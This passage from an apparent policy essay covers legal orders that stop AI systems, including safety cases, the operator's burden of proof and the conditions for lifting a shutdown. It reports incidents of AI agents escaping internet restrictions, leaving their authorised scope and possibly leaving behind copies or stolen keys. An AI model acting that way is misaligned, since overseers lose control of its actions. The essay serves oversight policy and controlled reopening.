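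A low threshold also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. Perez describes the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell on an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and became caught in the steps. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button without permission or proof, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. An official who needs little proof may hesitate too, especially if she expects blame for a wrongful shutdown. The law should therefore name the person who has a duty to decide.

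The short hold works well with the graded order because it gives time to test control before the hearing, where the results can guide the choice between containment and shutdown. If the danger is misuse, or if the operator refuses to cooperate, the official doesn't have to prove lost control at any stage.

### Safety cases and the burden on the operator

A law could also make the operator prove that a system is safe before anyone reports a danger. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to the most advanced AI models and proposes that developers be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

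In September 2026, OpenAI proposed to make a safety case before frontier training continues. It had just paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz outlines the proposal. OpenAI would document how it contains and monitors a model, how well the model's behavior matches what people want, and how the company could pause training or return to an earlier version. Staff would record their dissents, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

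This moves the burden of proof to the operator, which must show that its next training run is safe enough before starting it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed a demanding version of this at the United Nations the same month, under which the company must prove that control will be kept. WPTV reports that he agreed companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people will keep control of them.

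However, OpenAI would be judging its own case. Mowshowitz would give more people a veto, including the board and members of the technical staff. He would also count an attempted breach as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, and he doubts that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to customers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both are part of OpenAI's organisation. For the burden to have legal force, someone outside the company would need the power to reject the case.

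A legislature should also consider how many companies would bear the burden of proof. In the example, all 1,000 operators would have to prove that their systems were safe, including the 980 whose systems had nothing wrong with them. That may be reasonable for a handful of frontier models, where missing one dangerous system could be catastrophic and the developers can afford the work, but it would be excessive for an airline's AI booking agent.

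### What should end an order

Perez found that none of the forty instruments he surveyed fully specifies when a stopped system may run again. He describes the staged return of Fable 5 as the kind of structured reopening that such rules almost entirely omit. The order should state what the operator must show before the system runs again, and that should depend on why the official stopped it. If the reason was a jailbreak, the operator should show that the jailbreak no longer works, which a shutdown drill would not do.

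If the order was based on the system's own conduct, the operator should first recreate the original failure with the fix in place. OpenAI did this after it paused internal access to a model built for long tasks (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards added. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. A replay like this is a sensible minimum, but an official should choose the situations herself and have someone else grade the results.

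She should also decide in advance how many clean runs are enough. If an agent left its authorised scope in 8 per cent of runs, about 37 clean runs would suggest that the rate had fallen, but it would take about 375 to show a tenfold improvement, to 0.8 per cent. The order must let the operator run the system in a sealed test, because a system that is completely off produces no new evidence. Airlines could similarly get permits to test the grounded 737 MAX without passengers.

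Next, the operator should demonstrate control in an unannounced drill, and account for every copy, stolen key and unauthorised account that the system might have left behind. Outsiders should then try to defeat the new safeguards before the order ends. OpenAI resumed its paused training on 1 October 2026 after adding safeguards. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. An official deciding whether to lift an order would want to know about such vulnerabilities beforehand. They don't establish that OpenAI was wrong to resume, since any large system has flaws and these may have been minor.

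Access should return in stages. Help Net Security reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI restored a more limited way for models to run code and assessed individual workloads before allowing them to resume. An official could similarly let an agent first read files, then send messages, then spend money. Each stage would produce evidence for deciding whether to allow the next, and a new violation would return the system to the previous stage.

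The operator should have to produce all this evidence, because it controls the system and the records. But the official should have to justify any extension of the order. Otherwise a company that has met every condition might wait indefinitely for an official who is afraid to sign. Kansas has to prove its case against a committed person again every year, but a review every few months seems more suitable for a system with paying users. At each review, the official would identify which condition the operator had failed to meet and give evidence of the failure. If she couldn't, the order would lapse.
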